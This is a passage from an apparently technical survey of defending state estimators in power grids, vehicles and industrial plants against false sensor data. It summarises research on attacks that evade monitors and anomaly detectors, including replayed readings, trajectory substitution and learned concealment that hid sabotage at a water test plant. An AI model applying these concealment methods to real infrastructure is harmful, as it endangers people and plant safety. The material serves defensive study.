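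The recording must be free of attacks, because it is the method's only information about how the system behaves. The system must also be linear and must not have changed since the recording was made. Yan and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work, although other researchers have extended the property the method relies on to several classes of them.

### A guarantee that fails abruptly

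Al-Eryani shows that an estimate can fail suddenly when slightly too many sensors are false, although engineers often expect it to become only slightly worse. The paper studies runtime assurance, in which a learned controller runs the system while a monitor checks the estimated state. If the state leaves a safe zone, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This means the learned controller doesn't have to be verified, but the monitor needs an accurate estimate of the state.

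With noise-free readings, a monitor that intervenes only when the state has actually left the zone can guarantee safety if, and essentially only if, the 2q condition holds. When the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical readings. The six-cell network with two trusted counters tolerates one false channel. Al-Eryani simulated an attack on two channels by an attacker who also influenced the learned controller. The largest overload passed the limit of 1 at step 16 and reached 52.9, but the monitor's estimate of it fell below 0.1, and the monitor never intervened during the 30 steps.

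That monitor was the most vulnerable kind because it picked one state that fitted the readings, and the attacker could choose which one. An ordinary least-squares estimate underestimated the load in the same attack but still triggered the fallback in time. Al-Eryani recommends a monitor that intervenes as soon as any state consistent with the readings is outside the zone. This monitor kept the network safe, with a peak of 0.58, but an attacker who pushes the system far enough can force it into fallback at will. The attack needs an almost perfect model of the network. The false readings were detected in 92 per cent of trials when the attacker's model was wrong by 1 per cent, and in 76 per cent when it was wrong by half a per cent.

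The 2q condition is either met or not, and an error of a fraction of a per cent in the defender's model can also change the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. A system may meet the condition only because the remaining sensors pick up some state too faintly to detect through any real noise. Al-Eryani therefore argues that anyone who publishes such a number should also state how strong a signal they required.

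## Why learned estimators are harder to protect

The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved on how many false sensors an estimator can tolerate also applies to learned estimators. If a system's equations are known, engineers can also prove that a particular estimator reaches this limit. But a neural network that maps readings straight to a state comes with no such proof, and several features of learned estimators make one hard to produce.

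### No expected reading to compare with

A residual test needs a predicted reading and the normal spread of the residual. A network that outputs only a state supplies neither. An engineer who knows the measurement function h can apply it to the network's estimate and compare the result with the reading, but engineers often use learned estimators because nobody can write h down. They could train a second network to predict the readings. A large residual might then mean an attack or a mistake by the second network, and a threshold high enough to allow for its mistakes also lets an attacker change the readings more without being detected.

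KalmanNet keeps an approximate measurement function h, so it still has a residual. But as Mehrfard and colleagues note, it does not carry the variance of its estimate from step to step. Without that variance, the engineer cannot calculate the residual's normal spread and has to set the threshold from residuals recorded in ordinary operation. That threshold may be wrong in other conditions.

### What training leaves open

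Training constrains a network's output only near the training examples. Its output for any other reading depends on the parameter values that training happened to produce. Engineers cannot solve this problem by collecting examples of every attack. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, point out that real attacks on power grids are rare and unsafe to stage, and that they vary in location, access, strength and aim.

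Small changes to an input can do damage even within the range of the training data. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that interpolate, meaning they reproduce every training example exactly, including its random error. If one target value was 2 metres too high by chance, the model has a spike at that example. A new input rarely lands on the spike by accident, but an attacker can nudge an input onto it.

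Peng and Yang prove that this weakness affects every interpolating model. Once the attacker's reach typically includes at least one training example, the worst-case error stops shrinking as the data grow. The error then rises as more examples come within reach, because the attacker has more spikes to choose from.

In one simulation, the models learned a simple curve from 80 noisy examples with inputs between −2 and 2. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

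| Model | No attack | Input moved by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional smoothing | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Smoothing that interpolates | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Neural network that interpolates | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second row is the most worrying for a designer, because ordinary testing would show almost nothing wrong with that model. The extra error is fairly simple to avoid by fitting the training data loosely enough. The theory assumes that training inputs fill the whole space of possible inputs, but the readings of 50 sensors measuring one car's position do not, because they nearly agree with one another. The result is a good reason to avoid overfitting, but it does not measure how vulnerable a vehicle's estimator is.

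### A memory that retains false readings

A recurrent network updates its memory with each reading, so a false reading can affect later estimates. The same happens in a Kalman filter, but engineers can calculate how fast the error will fade. With a trained network, they don't know in advance how fast the error will fade, or whether it will fade at all.

*ARB4WM* (2026) describes attacks on learned agents that control simulated machines using camera images and a recurrent estimate of their situation. False images early in a run could still influence the agents' decisions after the attack had stopped. Altering every other image also caused substantial harm, which suggests that one genuine image was not enough for the estimate to recover. Some of the lasting harm may instead have occurred because the agent had already moved to the wrong place, where it would still be even if its estimate recovered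 at once.

Engineers can avoid the problem with a contracting network. If two copies of such a network start with different memories and receive the same readings, their memories move closer together. Suppose the gap shrinks to at most a fraction ρ of its size at each step. After n genuine readings, at most ρⁿ of the effect of an attack remains. If the attack continues, and each false reading shifts the memory by at most c, the total shift is at most

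c + ρc + ρ²c + … = c / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75 and c = 10 metres, this is 40 metres, which equals the full false offset in the earlier Kalman example. Contraction makes the effect of an attack on the network fade after the attack ends, but gives little protection while the attack continues.

Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, prove that for one type of contracting network, raising a single gain can bring the error as close to zero as desired, at an exponential rate. On a real mobile robot, their network was more accurate than an ordinary one built from gated recurrent units, which KalmanNet also uses. Training had also made the ordinary networks contracting, although nothing forced them to be. If that holds beyond this task, long-lasting contamination may be less common than the design of recurrent networks suggests.

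### An output that has to change

A classifier that labels an image as a lorry should usually give the same label when a few pixels change slightly, and a defender can try to prove that it will. An estimator performs regression, so it outputs a number on a continuous scale. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that a regression output has to change when the input does. If all 50 sensors report that the car is a metre further along the road, the estimate should move by a metre. The attacker also doesn't need to push the input across a decision boundary, so even a small false offset can cause some error.

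A defender can at least limit how fast the output changes. If f now stands for the whole estimator, the limit is

|f(y + a) − f(y)| ≤ L‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the size of the attack and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the input. Let ‖a‖ be the sum of the changes to all the readings. For the plain average of 50 sensors, L is 1/50. If an attacker adds 40 metres to ten of the readings, ‖a‖ is 400 and the error is at most 8 metres, which is exactly the error found earlier.

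A neural network also has a finite L if its weights are finite and it uses the usual components. L limits the network's behaviour on every input, even one far from the training data, and *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025) relies on this. However, L may be very large and is hard to calculate.

The limit L‖a‖ gives no protection against an attacker who can report any number, because ‖a‖ is then unbounded. Reducing L does not solve this. When the car really moves one metre, all 50 readings change by one metre, so ‖a‖ is 50 and the estimate must change by one metre. Any estimator that follows the car correctly therefore needs an L of at least 1/50, and the plain average already has this minimum value.

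A small L is the wrong goal when only a few sensors are false. With five sensors, L is 1/5 for the mean and 1 for the median, because moving the middle reading by a metre can move the median by a metre. Yet in the earlier example the median withstood two false readings and the mean did not. The median is safer because it stops responding to a reading once that reading moves far enough from the others, and L does not measure this.

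Proofs about learned estimators often rely on assumptions that an attacker can violate. *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems* (2026) guarantees a bounded internal state only for bounded readings, and *Unsupervised Physics-Informed Neural Network-based Nonlinear Observer design for autonomous systems* (2024) assumes that measurement noise stays below a fixed constant. An operator can enforce a bound by rejecting impossible readings, but the bound may be too loose to help. For example, on a one-kilometre road, an attacker who controls 40 of the 50 sensors could still shift the average reading by up to 800 metres.

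Nguyen and Raff tried to make networks less sensitive without making them unresponsive. During training, they compared the network's output at each example with its output at random points nearby, and penalised large differences. To allow for legitimate change, they did not penalise differences smaller than the gap between the example's target value and its nearest neighbour's. They tested the networks against an attacker who knew everything about them and could change every normalised input by up to 0.1.

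The table gives the mean squared error for four of the six tasks. The last two resemble what estimators do in cyber-physical systems, because the network estimates wear in a ship's engine from 16 simulated measurements.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
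| Wear in a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Wear in a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The defence halved the error under attack on house prices while barely raising the error without an attack. On CT slices, it raised the error without an attack by about half. For the compressor, it cut the error under attack by a third, but left it at 38 times the error without an attack. For the turbine, it made almost no difference. The defence was the best of those tested on five of the six tasks. The attacks were small compared with a 40-metre false offset.

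### Physical laws instead of attacked examples

Engineers who cannot collect examples of attacks can still make a network respect physical laws. In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), Falas, Asprou and colleagues found that a physics-informed network was up to about 93 per cent more accurate than an equivalent plain network when an attacker manipulated data at a critical bus. Their 2026 study tests a new version more thoroughly.

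The network receives the active and reactive power entering or leaving the grid at each bus. Active power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth and affects voltage. The network outputs the size and angle of the voltage at each bus, along with cleaned-up values for both kinds of power. Two of the four parts of the training loss measure the errors in voltage size and angle. The other two measure the difference between the cleaned-up power values and the active and reactive power calculated from the estimated voltages using the full AC power equations.

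Someone has to decide how much each part should count. Falas and colleagues let training decide, by giving each part a trainable number s and minimising the sum of

½ e^(−2s) × loss + s

over the four parts. The factor e^(−2s) is the weight. For a fixed loss, the best s gives a weight of 1/loss, so a part with a small error gets a large weight and no part dominates just because its numbers are bigger. The added s stops the network from lowering its score by reducing every weight to nearly zero. A further penalty applies if the combined weight of the two physics parts falls below that of the two voltage parts. In practice the physics parts dominated for about the first 20 of 100 rounds of training, and their combined weight then settled at about 0.38 times that of the others.

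The researchers trained the network on 14,822 snapshots of a standard 118-bus test grid, with ordinary noise and no attacks. They then simulated an attacker who knows the grid's layout and alters data in transit within one zone of 10 to 16 buses. For each snapshot, the attacker looks for the false grid state that differs most from the true one while meeting many conditions. Voltages must stay within 5 per cent of their nominal value, the zone's total power must barely change, and power flows across its border must stay nearly the same. Residuals must also stay below 95 per cent of the largest seen in normal operation. In a second, stricter version, the residual at each bus must nearly match its value before the attack.

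There were three zones, with about 3,700 attacked snapshots for each combination of zone and regime. The table gives the mean absolute error in thousandths, averaged over voltage magnitudes and angles at all 118 buses. "Fixed" means the researchers tuned the weights beforehand, and "frozen" means they trained a new network throughout with the adaptive network's final weights.

| Attack regime | Zone | Adaptive weights | Fixed weights | Frozen weights |
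|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Basic | 2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| Basic | 3 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Matched residuals | 1 | 10.5 | 17.7 | 16.1 |
| Matched residuals | 2 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 11.3 |
| Matched residuals | 3 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 51.8 |

Adaptive weighting gave the lowest error in all six cases. Overall, the error was 55 per cent lower than with fixed weights (38 per cent in the basic regime and 61 per cent in the stricter one). It was 72 per cent lower than with frozen weights, so changing the weights during training mattered as well as their final values. The 99th percentile error fell by 52 per cent for voltage magnitude and 43 per cent for angle.

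The comparison included only physics-informed networks, so it shows that one way of training them is better than others, but not that they resist attacks better than older methods. The researchers compared the adaptive network with the fixed and frozen versions and with an earlier design of their own, retrained on the larger grid, but did not test a conventional least-squares estimator on the same attacks. The adaptive network also finished training with the lowest loss on clean data, so some of its advantage may come from better general accuracy.

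The attack was also designed without using the network's parameters or outputs. It maximised the difference between the false and true grid states rather than the network's error. Falas and colleagues describe the stricter regime as the same attack with extra conditions, which should leave the attacker less freedom to distort the grid state. Yet the adaptive network's average error was 71 per cent higher in that regime. Maximising the distortion of the grid state evidently does not maximise the network's error, so an attacker who targeted that error directly could probably do more harm.

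As with the injection a = Hc, the physical equations cannot expose a false state x′ that satisfies them as well as the true state x does. The network gives the same estimate x̂ whether the grid is under attack or has really moved to x′. Whatever the estimate is,

|x̂ − x| + |x̂ − x′| ≥ |x − x′|

so a network that stays close to x during the attack must be wrong by most of the distance when the grid really is in state x′. It resists the attack by favouring the kinds of state it saw in training. This is sensible if x′ is very unlikely, but it could also make the network slow to recognise a real emergency.

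### Training against the worst case

In adversarial training, engineers look for the most damaging change to each training example, within a set limit, and train the estimator on the changed version. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, applied this to the Kalman filter, where they could calculate the worst change exactly. Their filter minimises the average of

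max ‖x − L(Y + δ)‖², over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here Y is the full sequence of readings, L is the matrix that turns it into an estimate (not the Lipschitz constant), and ε is the limit on the total size of the attack.

A single step of the example filter, with P = 1 and R = 3, shows the tradeoff. Let e be the filter's error without an attack. If the filter's gain is K, an attacker who can shift the reading by up to ε can add Kε to the size of that error, which makes the squared error (|e| + Kε)². A smaller K reduces the harm but makes less use of genuine readings. The table gives the mean squared error in square metres.

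| Gain K | No attack | Shift of up to 0.5 m | Shift of up to 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (Kalman filter) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.69 |
| 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best gain against shifts of up to half a metre is about 0.16, and it adds little error when there is no attack. If shifts can exceed about 1.25 metres, the best policy is to ignore the sensor, even though its ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1.73 metres. Adversarial training against large attacks can therefore produce an estimator that does not use its sensor.

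This calculation assumes an attacker who knows the true state and always pushes the estimate further in the direction of its existing error. With a 2-metre shift, an attacker who did not know that direction could raise the Kalman filter's mean squared error only to 1.00, instead of 1.69. Training against the stronger attacker gives up accuracy to prevent harm that few real attackers could cause.

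The trade-off is worst when part of the state is hard to infer from the readings. Suppose a position sensor takes two readings a tenth of a second apart, and the estimator infers velocity from the difference. If an attacker lowers the first reading by half a metre and raises the second by the same amount, the velocity is wrong by 10 metres per second. If the readings were a second apart, the error would be 1 metre per second. Observability is how well the readings determine the state. Zhang and colleagues measure it with the observability Gramian, a matrix that describes how strongly each state affects the readings. They prove upper and lower bounds on the extra error an attack can cause, and both bounds fall as observability improves. A better-placed or additional sensor may therefore help more than a different training method.

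Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network with two layers of ten neurons on the same problem, and its trade-off between accuracy and robustness was about the same as the linear estimator's. They had to search for damaging changes to the network's input instead of calculating the worst one, so its true worst-case error may be higher. The problem was linear with Gaussian noise, where a network has little to gain, so the result does not rule out an advantage on harder problems.

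In another test, they added a slow oscillation to a sensor's readings to imitate drift. Their robust filter did substantially better than the ordinary Kalman filter, which remained the best when there was no drift.

### Certified limits and the attacks they cover

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against a change that its search missed. Certification is meant to provide one by proving that no attack below a certain size can move the output by more than a chosen tolerance. *FS-IQA* (2025), a study of networks that score image quality, calls certification fundamentally harder for continuous outputs than for classification.

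The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. The estimator runs many times on copies of the input with different random noise, and the user takes the average output. Averaging flattens narrow spikes, so the smoothed output cannot change abruptly. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive how large an attack the average can withstand. In the simplest version, the certified size is

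R = σ √ln(1 + T² / C)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, T is the tolerance, and C is the variance of the outputs across the noisy copies. R measures the whole attack by the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

This formula gives poor protection against large attacks because of the logarithm. To certify an attack the same size as the noise (R = σ), the tolerance must be 1.3 times the standard deviation of the outputs. For an attack three times as large, it must be 90 times the standard deviation. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger attacks but blurs the input. Zhang and Frank improve the result by also measuring the slope of the smoothed output. For an exactly linear estimator, such as a plain average, their certificate reduces to the sensitivity bound L‖a‖.

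They tested the improved method on two image tasks. For a network that estimated the rotation of a handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the average certified size was 0.21. An attacker who spread a change of that size evenly over the image's 784 pixels could alter each by 0.0075. The second network estimated a person's age from a photograph, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of six years. The average certified size was 2.15, or about 0.02 for each of 12,288 colour values if spread evenly. The leading earlier method certified 0.12 on the first task and 0.82 on the second.

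The guarantee is statistical, because the user estimates C and the slope from a finite number of noisy copies. The researchers searched for attacks on 100 digits and found two where a change smaller than the certified size shifted the estimate by more than the tolerance. For most digits the certificate was conservative, and the smallest successful attack they found was on average 3.4 times the certified size. The age certificates used 5,000 noisy copies per photograph, which would be a heavy computing load for a vehicle that needs many estimates a second.

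Certificates for moving systems have similar limits. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies smoothing to forecasts of road users' paths, but the underlying theory covers only sufficiently small attacks. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies driving systems that combine camera and lidar, and reports a 53 per cent improvement over single-sensor models against rotation. Rotating an object changes both sensors' data consistently, but an attacker who falsifies lidar points need not match them to the camera data.

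Without a certificate, a system that combines sensors can seem more secure than it is. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests five learned fusion designs against eight kinds of change to the camera image and three to the radar data. Moderate changes to the image alone severely degraded the results. Changes to the radar data did less harm, partly because the designs relied mainly on the camera. If a network has learned to give the second sensor little weight, that sensor cannot correct errors in the first.

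These certificates are suited to attacks that slightly change many inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the values in a weather grid. None of them covers the attacker Fang and colleagues assume, who can set a reading to any value. A median offers a much stronger guarantee against a few very large errors.

### Corrupted training data

All these defences assume that the training data are genuine. An attacker who falsifies readings while engineers collect the data can teach the estimator a false relationship, and the estimator will then make errors in use without further attacks. Interpolating models are especially vulnerable because they reproduce false examples exactly.

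*Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) shows how to learn a linear system from a partly corrupted recording. At each time step, an attack occurs with a fixed probability of less than one half. It disturbs the system's state instead of falsifying its sensors, so the readings are accurate measurements of a disturbed system. The designer builds in a "defence filter" beforehand to restrict the attack to certain channels.

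The method first fits a model by minimising the sum of the residuals' sizes rather than the sum of their squares. This limits the influence of a few huge residuals, much as a median does. Next, it marks a time step as clean if the residuals have been tiny for several steps in a row, which gives the effects of earlier attacks time to die away. Finally, it refits the model by ordinary least squares, using only the clean steps.

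For an accurate result, the attack rate p must be below both one half and 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of a disturbance that survives from one step to the next. A system that retains 90 per cent of each disturbance can tolerate attacks on fewer than one step in ten. The researchers simulated a system with 100 state variables and ρ = 0.5, using recordings of up to 2,500 steps. Their first-stage fit was more accurate than least squares both when 10 per cent of steps were attacked and when 30 per cent were. With 10 per cent attacked, the final fit was accurate when the researchers required nine consecutive residuals below one millionth, but inaccurate when they required only seven or used a looser threshold.

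The method would need changes before it could clean the data for a typical learned estimator. Its model has no measurement noise, and with real sensors almost no residual would fall below one millionth. It also requires a linear system and prior knowledge of how the sensors relate to the state. Its guarantee does not cover an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings themselves.

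## Anomaly detection and the false readings it accepts

Engineers can use a clean recording of a system to train both the estimator and an anomaly detector, a model of normal data that flags readings unlike those in the recording. Fang and colleagues see advantages in this approach and use it as the first stage of their own defence, but they warn that such a detector can accept readings from a complete journey that never happened.

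### Compressing and rebuilding the readings

The usual anomaly detector is a reconstruction detector, often a type of neural network called an autoencoder. The first half of the network compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers, and the second half rebuilds the readings from them. Engineers train it on data from normal operation until the rebuilt readings closely match the originals. Because the compressed version has too few numbers to copy everything, the network has to rely on regularities in the data, such as one reading always being the sum of two others. It therefore rebuilds readings inaccurately when they break these regularities.

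In service, the detector computes the average squared difference between the n readings r and their rebuilt versions v:

error = [(r1 − v1)² + … + (rn − vn)²] / n

A reconstruction-based anomaly detector raises an alarm if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied one such detector in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019). Its threshold was the value that 99.5 per cent of the training errors fell below, and it averaged the error over several time steps to reduce false alarms.

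In the earlier example, three power meters read x1, x2 and x1 − x2, so any two readings determine the third. A simple linear autoencoder trained on clean data would learn to output the nearest set of readings that obeys this rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.04.

| Readings | Rebuilt readings | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, 3.0, 2.3 (genuine) | 5.1, 2.9, 2.2 | 0.010 | No |
| 6.0, 3.0, 2.3 (one false) | 5.77, 3.23, 2.53 | 0.054 | Yes |
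| 6.0, 3.0, 3.3 (two false) | 6.1, 2.9, 3.2 | 0.010 | No |

The detector catches the single false reading without the grid's equations or an example of an attack. Like the residual test, it misses the coordinated pair because the false readings satisfy the rule. Most practical detectors take in several time steps together, so they can also learn how readings change. A car whose reported position jumps 40 metres sideways between two readings would produce a large error.

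Anomaly detection is attractive mainly because training needs only normal data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes normal industrial behaviour as repetitive and usually easier to record than a range of attacks. Fang and colleagues add that the method assumes no limit on the number of attacked sensors, and that designers can substitute better networks as they appear.

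### A journey that is possible but false

A reconstruction detector tests only whether a sequence of readings could occur, so an attacker can evade it through trajectory substitution, which replaces the true sequence with a false but physically possible one. If the false sequence resembles the training data, the detector has no basis for raising an alarm.

In a simple example from Fang and colleagues, the attacker adds the same distance h to every position. Suppose a car is at 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040 metres in three successive seconds. With h = 3,970, the readings become 4,970, 4,990 and 5,010 metres. The car still seems to cover 20 metres a second and its path keeps its shape, but every position is wrong by 3,970 metres. That is roughly the width of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, which Fang and colleagues use to show how large the error could be even if the attacker has to stay within one town.

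They calculated this figure without running a detector on the shifted path. They also report it as a normalised error of 3,970, far above the 122 that the sparse-attack detector reached in their tests, but that comparison depends on their choice of path. Their measure divides the root-mean-square error by the square root of the average position, which they set to 1. If the positions averaged 1,000 metres, the same shift would give a normalised error of about 126, although the error in metres would be just as large.

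A shift that begins mid-journey can reveal the attack, because the first false reading jumps by nearly four kilometres. An attacker can avoid the jump by making the false path branch off from the true one. Suppose the car turns left at a junction but the readings show it going straight on. After a minute at 20 metres per second, the reported position is about 1,700 metres from the true one, even though each step between readings was physically possible.

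### When substitution fails

Some detectors can rule out many false paths. A detector trained on positions in one town may learn where the roads are, so it could reject a path shifted by 3,970 metres, which would probably run through buildings. This limits the attacker's choice of false paths much more than it limits the size of the position error, because readings from any other real journey across town would still look normal.

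In an industrial plant, the normal range may be narrow. If a tank always holds between 2 and 3 metres of water, a normal-looking sequence of readings can be wrong by at most 1 metre while the true level is also normal. Fang and colleagues put the largest possible error at the distance between the two valid trajectories that are farthest apart, but that limit does not apply once the attack has pushed the system outside its normal range. For example, an attacker who has opened a valve can replay yesterday's readings while the tank overflows.

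Untouched sensors give better protection, provided that the detector examines all the sensors together. For the 50 sensors that measure one car's position, a linear autoencoder that compresses the readings to a single number would rebuild each one as their average. If an attacker adds 40 metres to ten of the readings, the average moves by 8 metres, so the false readings are 32 metres from their rebuilt values and the genuine ones are only 8 metres from theirs. The detector raises an alarm, and the largest errors identify the false sensors.

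With 40 false sensors, the average moves by 32 metres. The detector still raises an alarm, but the genuine readings now have the 32-metre errors. An operator who discarded the sensors with the largest errors would discard the ten good ones. A joint detector can therefore reveal a substitution that affects most of the sensors without helping the estimator find the true position. To recover that position, Fang and colleagues also check each reading against a predicted path.

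### Changing several sensors together

Attackers who know which sensors the detector compares need to replace only some of the readings. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) studied a detector closely related to the reconstruction detector. It predicts each important sensor's reading from the other sensors and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs from the prediction by more than that sensor's threshold. To falsify one reading by a large amount without raising an alarm, the attacker must also adjust the readings used to predict it, and each adjustment may trigger an alarm for another sensor.

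Ghafouri and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole system and can alter a limited number of sensors. The attacker tries to make one critical reading as wrong as possible while keeping every difference between predicted and reported readings below its threshold. Finding the best attack is computationally hard in general. For linear predictors, they used a standard optimisation solver. For neural networks, they replaced each network with a linear approximation, adjusted the attack slightly, checked the result against the real network and repeated.

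The attacks were tested on a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements, five of them critical for safety. The detectors were trained on 20 simulations of 72 hours each. In one attack, the reactor's pressure passed its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals after two hours, which could cause an explosion in a real plant. Neural networks predicted the sensor readings more accurately than linear regression did, but they were often much more vulnerable to attack. Averaging the two kinds of prediction did not solve the problem.

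Ghafouri and colleagues then adjusted the thresholds of the linear detectors. They lowered the threshold for the most vulnerable sensor, which measures the level in a unit called the stripper, and raised it for the reactor temperature sensor, where an attack could do the least damage. Repeating this process greatly reduced the worst attack's effect without increasing the total number of false alarms. The improvement takes little effort, but they demonstrated it only for linear detectors.

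Erba and colleagues studied reconstruction detectors and attackers who want to conceal physical sabotage. They used two water systems, a simulated network called BATADAL with 43 sensors and a real test installation in Singapore called WADI, from which they used 82 sensors. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of time steps under attack that it flagged. Lower recall means better concealment.

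| Sensors altered | How the attacker chose the false readings | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replayed normal readings from earlier days | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Used full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Used a network trained on normal readings | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replayed normal readings from earlier days | 0.36 | 0.64 |
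| One controller's | Used full knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Used a network trained on normal readings | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The attack in the second row is the simplest form of trajectory substitution, and it came six years before Fang and colleagues described the problem for state estimation. The attacker needed no knowledge of the detector and no computation. In the trained-network attack, the attacker eavesdrops on normal operation, trains their own autoencoder, and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. This worked without access to the detector, and 16 hours of recorded data were enough on WADI.

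These experiments also show how much untouched sensors help detection. On BATADAL, replaying a chosen subset of sensors usually caused more alarms than concealing nothing, until the subset reached about 40 of the 43. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95 per cent of the sensors, but their results do not support such a general rule. Replaying only the sensors attached to one BATADAL controller cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36, and replaying three or more well-chosen sensors also reduced recall on WADI. An attacker with full knowledge could lower recall on WADI to 0.12 by altering four sensors.

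In a live trial at the WADI installation, the detector flagged four of five acts of sabotage when the researchers did not try to hide them, and none when they altered the sensor readings in real time. The trial shows that an attacker can compute false readings fast enough to evade the detector. It does not show how hard it would be to insert them, because the researchers simulated the network intrusion.

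### Looking for missing noise

Recent work on power grids exploits the mistakes that attackers make when they learn from data. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) considers an attacker who has past readings but not the grid's equations, and who replaces all of the grid's readings with the output of a trained network. Such networks usually learn by minimising squared error, which is lowest when the output is the average of all the readings that could accompany a given input. This averaging removes most of the meters' random error.

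The false readings therefore agree with one another too well. In the three-meter example, a network imitating the state (6, 3) might produce readings of 6.0, 3.0 and 3.0, which leave no residual. Real meters almost never agree so exactly. The usual test on a grid cannot detect this because it raises an alarm only when the residuals are too large.

Liu and colleagues add a lower limit. Their test raises an alarm if the total squared residual, weighted by each meter's accuracy, is outside the middle 95 per cent of values seen in normal operation. They tried it against three published types of learned attack on simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. It detected 89 to 93 per cent of the attacks on the small grid and 99 per cent on the large one, whereas the usual test detected at most 5 per cent. It also raised an alarm on about 4 per cent of normal snapshots. With a snapshot every 15 minutes,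 that would mean nearly four false alarms a day.

When applied to the same residuals, an autoencoder and two other standard anomaly detectors flagged at most 6 per cent of the attacks, about as often as they flagged normal data. These methods flag values far from the usual ones, but the attacks' residuals were closer to zero than usual.

The new test's performance depends on the type of noise in the meter readings. When the researchers replaced the Gaussian noise with other kinds, detection of one attack on the small grid fell to between 70 and 88 per cent. An attacker might also try to evade the test by stopping training early, while the network's errors still make the residuals large enough to look normal. This did not work in the two cases tested. By the time training had gone far enough for the attack to pass the usual test, the new test caught at least 73 per cent of the false readings.

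A more obvious countermeasure is to add artificial noise, as the attacker in Khojasteh and colleagues' study did. Liu and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to future work. Their test also cannot catch the older injection a = Hc, which leaves the residuals unchanged. The detection rates are impressive for attackers who use current learning methods unmodified, but attackers could probably modify those methods quite easily.

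### Looking for small physical inconsistencies

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, study attacks that change the readings very little. Some parts of a grid's state hardly affect its meter readings. For example, if a reading equals x1 + 0.01·x2, changing x2 by 1 changes the reading by only 0.01. An attacker can hide such a change within ordinary noise and still move the estimate a long way. In their simulations, the estimated state shifted by more than 5 per cent while the residual stayed low. The attacker can alter every meter and has plenty of past data to learn the grid's behaviour from.

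Their detector also learns from past readings. It separates the patterns in which readings normally vary from the combinations that should stay close to zero, such as y1 − y2 − y3 for the three meters, and raises an alarm when those combinations grow. To prepare the data, Li and colleagues divide a whole snapshot by one number, so that if y1 − y2 − y3 was zero before, it is zero afterwards. Many other methods rescale each meter separately, which changes the physical relation between the readings.

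The new detector was compared with four other methods on grids of 14 to 118 buses. An autoencoder gave no visible response on the smallest grid but worked better on larger ones. A recurrent network and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) did well on the smallest grid but raised false alarms on the larger ones. The new detector responded clearly in every case. Under the more realistic AC equations, the new detector's scores became more erratic but still stood out during the attack, while the autoencoder got worse on all the grids.

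The method works with noise of up to about 1 per cent of the nominal value, a level Li and colleagues consider typical of modern grid meters. With noise above about 8 per cent, an attacker could shift the state by 5 per cent unnoticed. Missing data did less harm on larger grids, which have more redundant meters. The 118-bus system could lose up to about 135 meters with only a small drop in performance.

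The detector measures the part of the false data that breaks the grid's physical rules. An attacker who learns those rules from noisy recordings will get them slightly wrong and leave a trace. Li and colleagues prove a limit on the size of this trace, and the limit halves if the attacker records for four times as long. An attacker who knows the rules exactly can choose false data a = Hc, which leaves no trace. Neither of these grid detectors closes the gap that Fang and colleagues describe. They make it harder to produce a convincing false sequence, which helps against outsiders but much less against someone who has the operator's own model.

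### Scores that random guessing can match

Published results often overstate how well anomaly detectors work, even against attackers who do not try to hide. Much of the overstatement comes from a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags any one of them.

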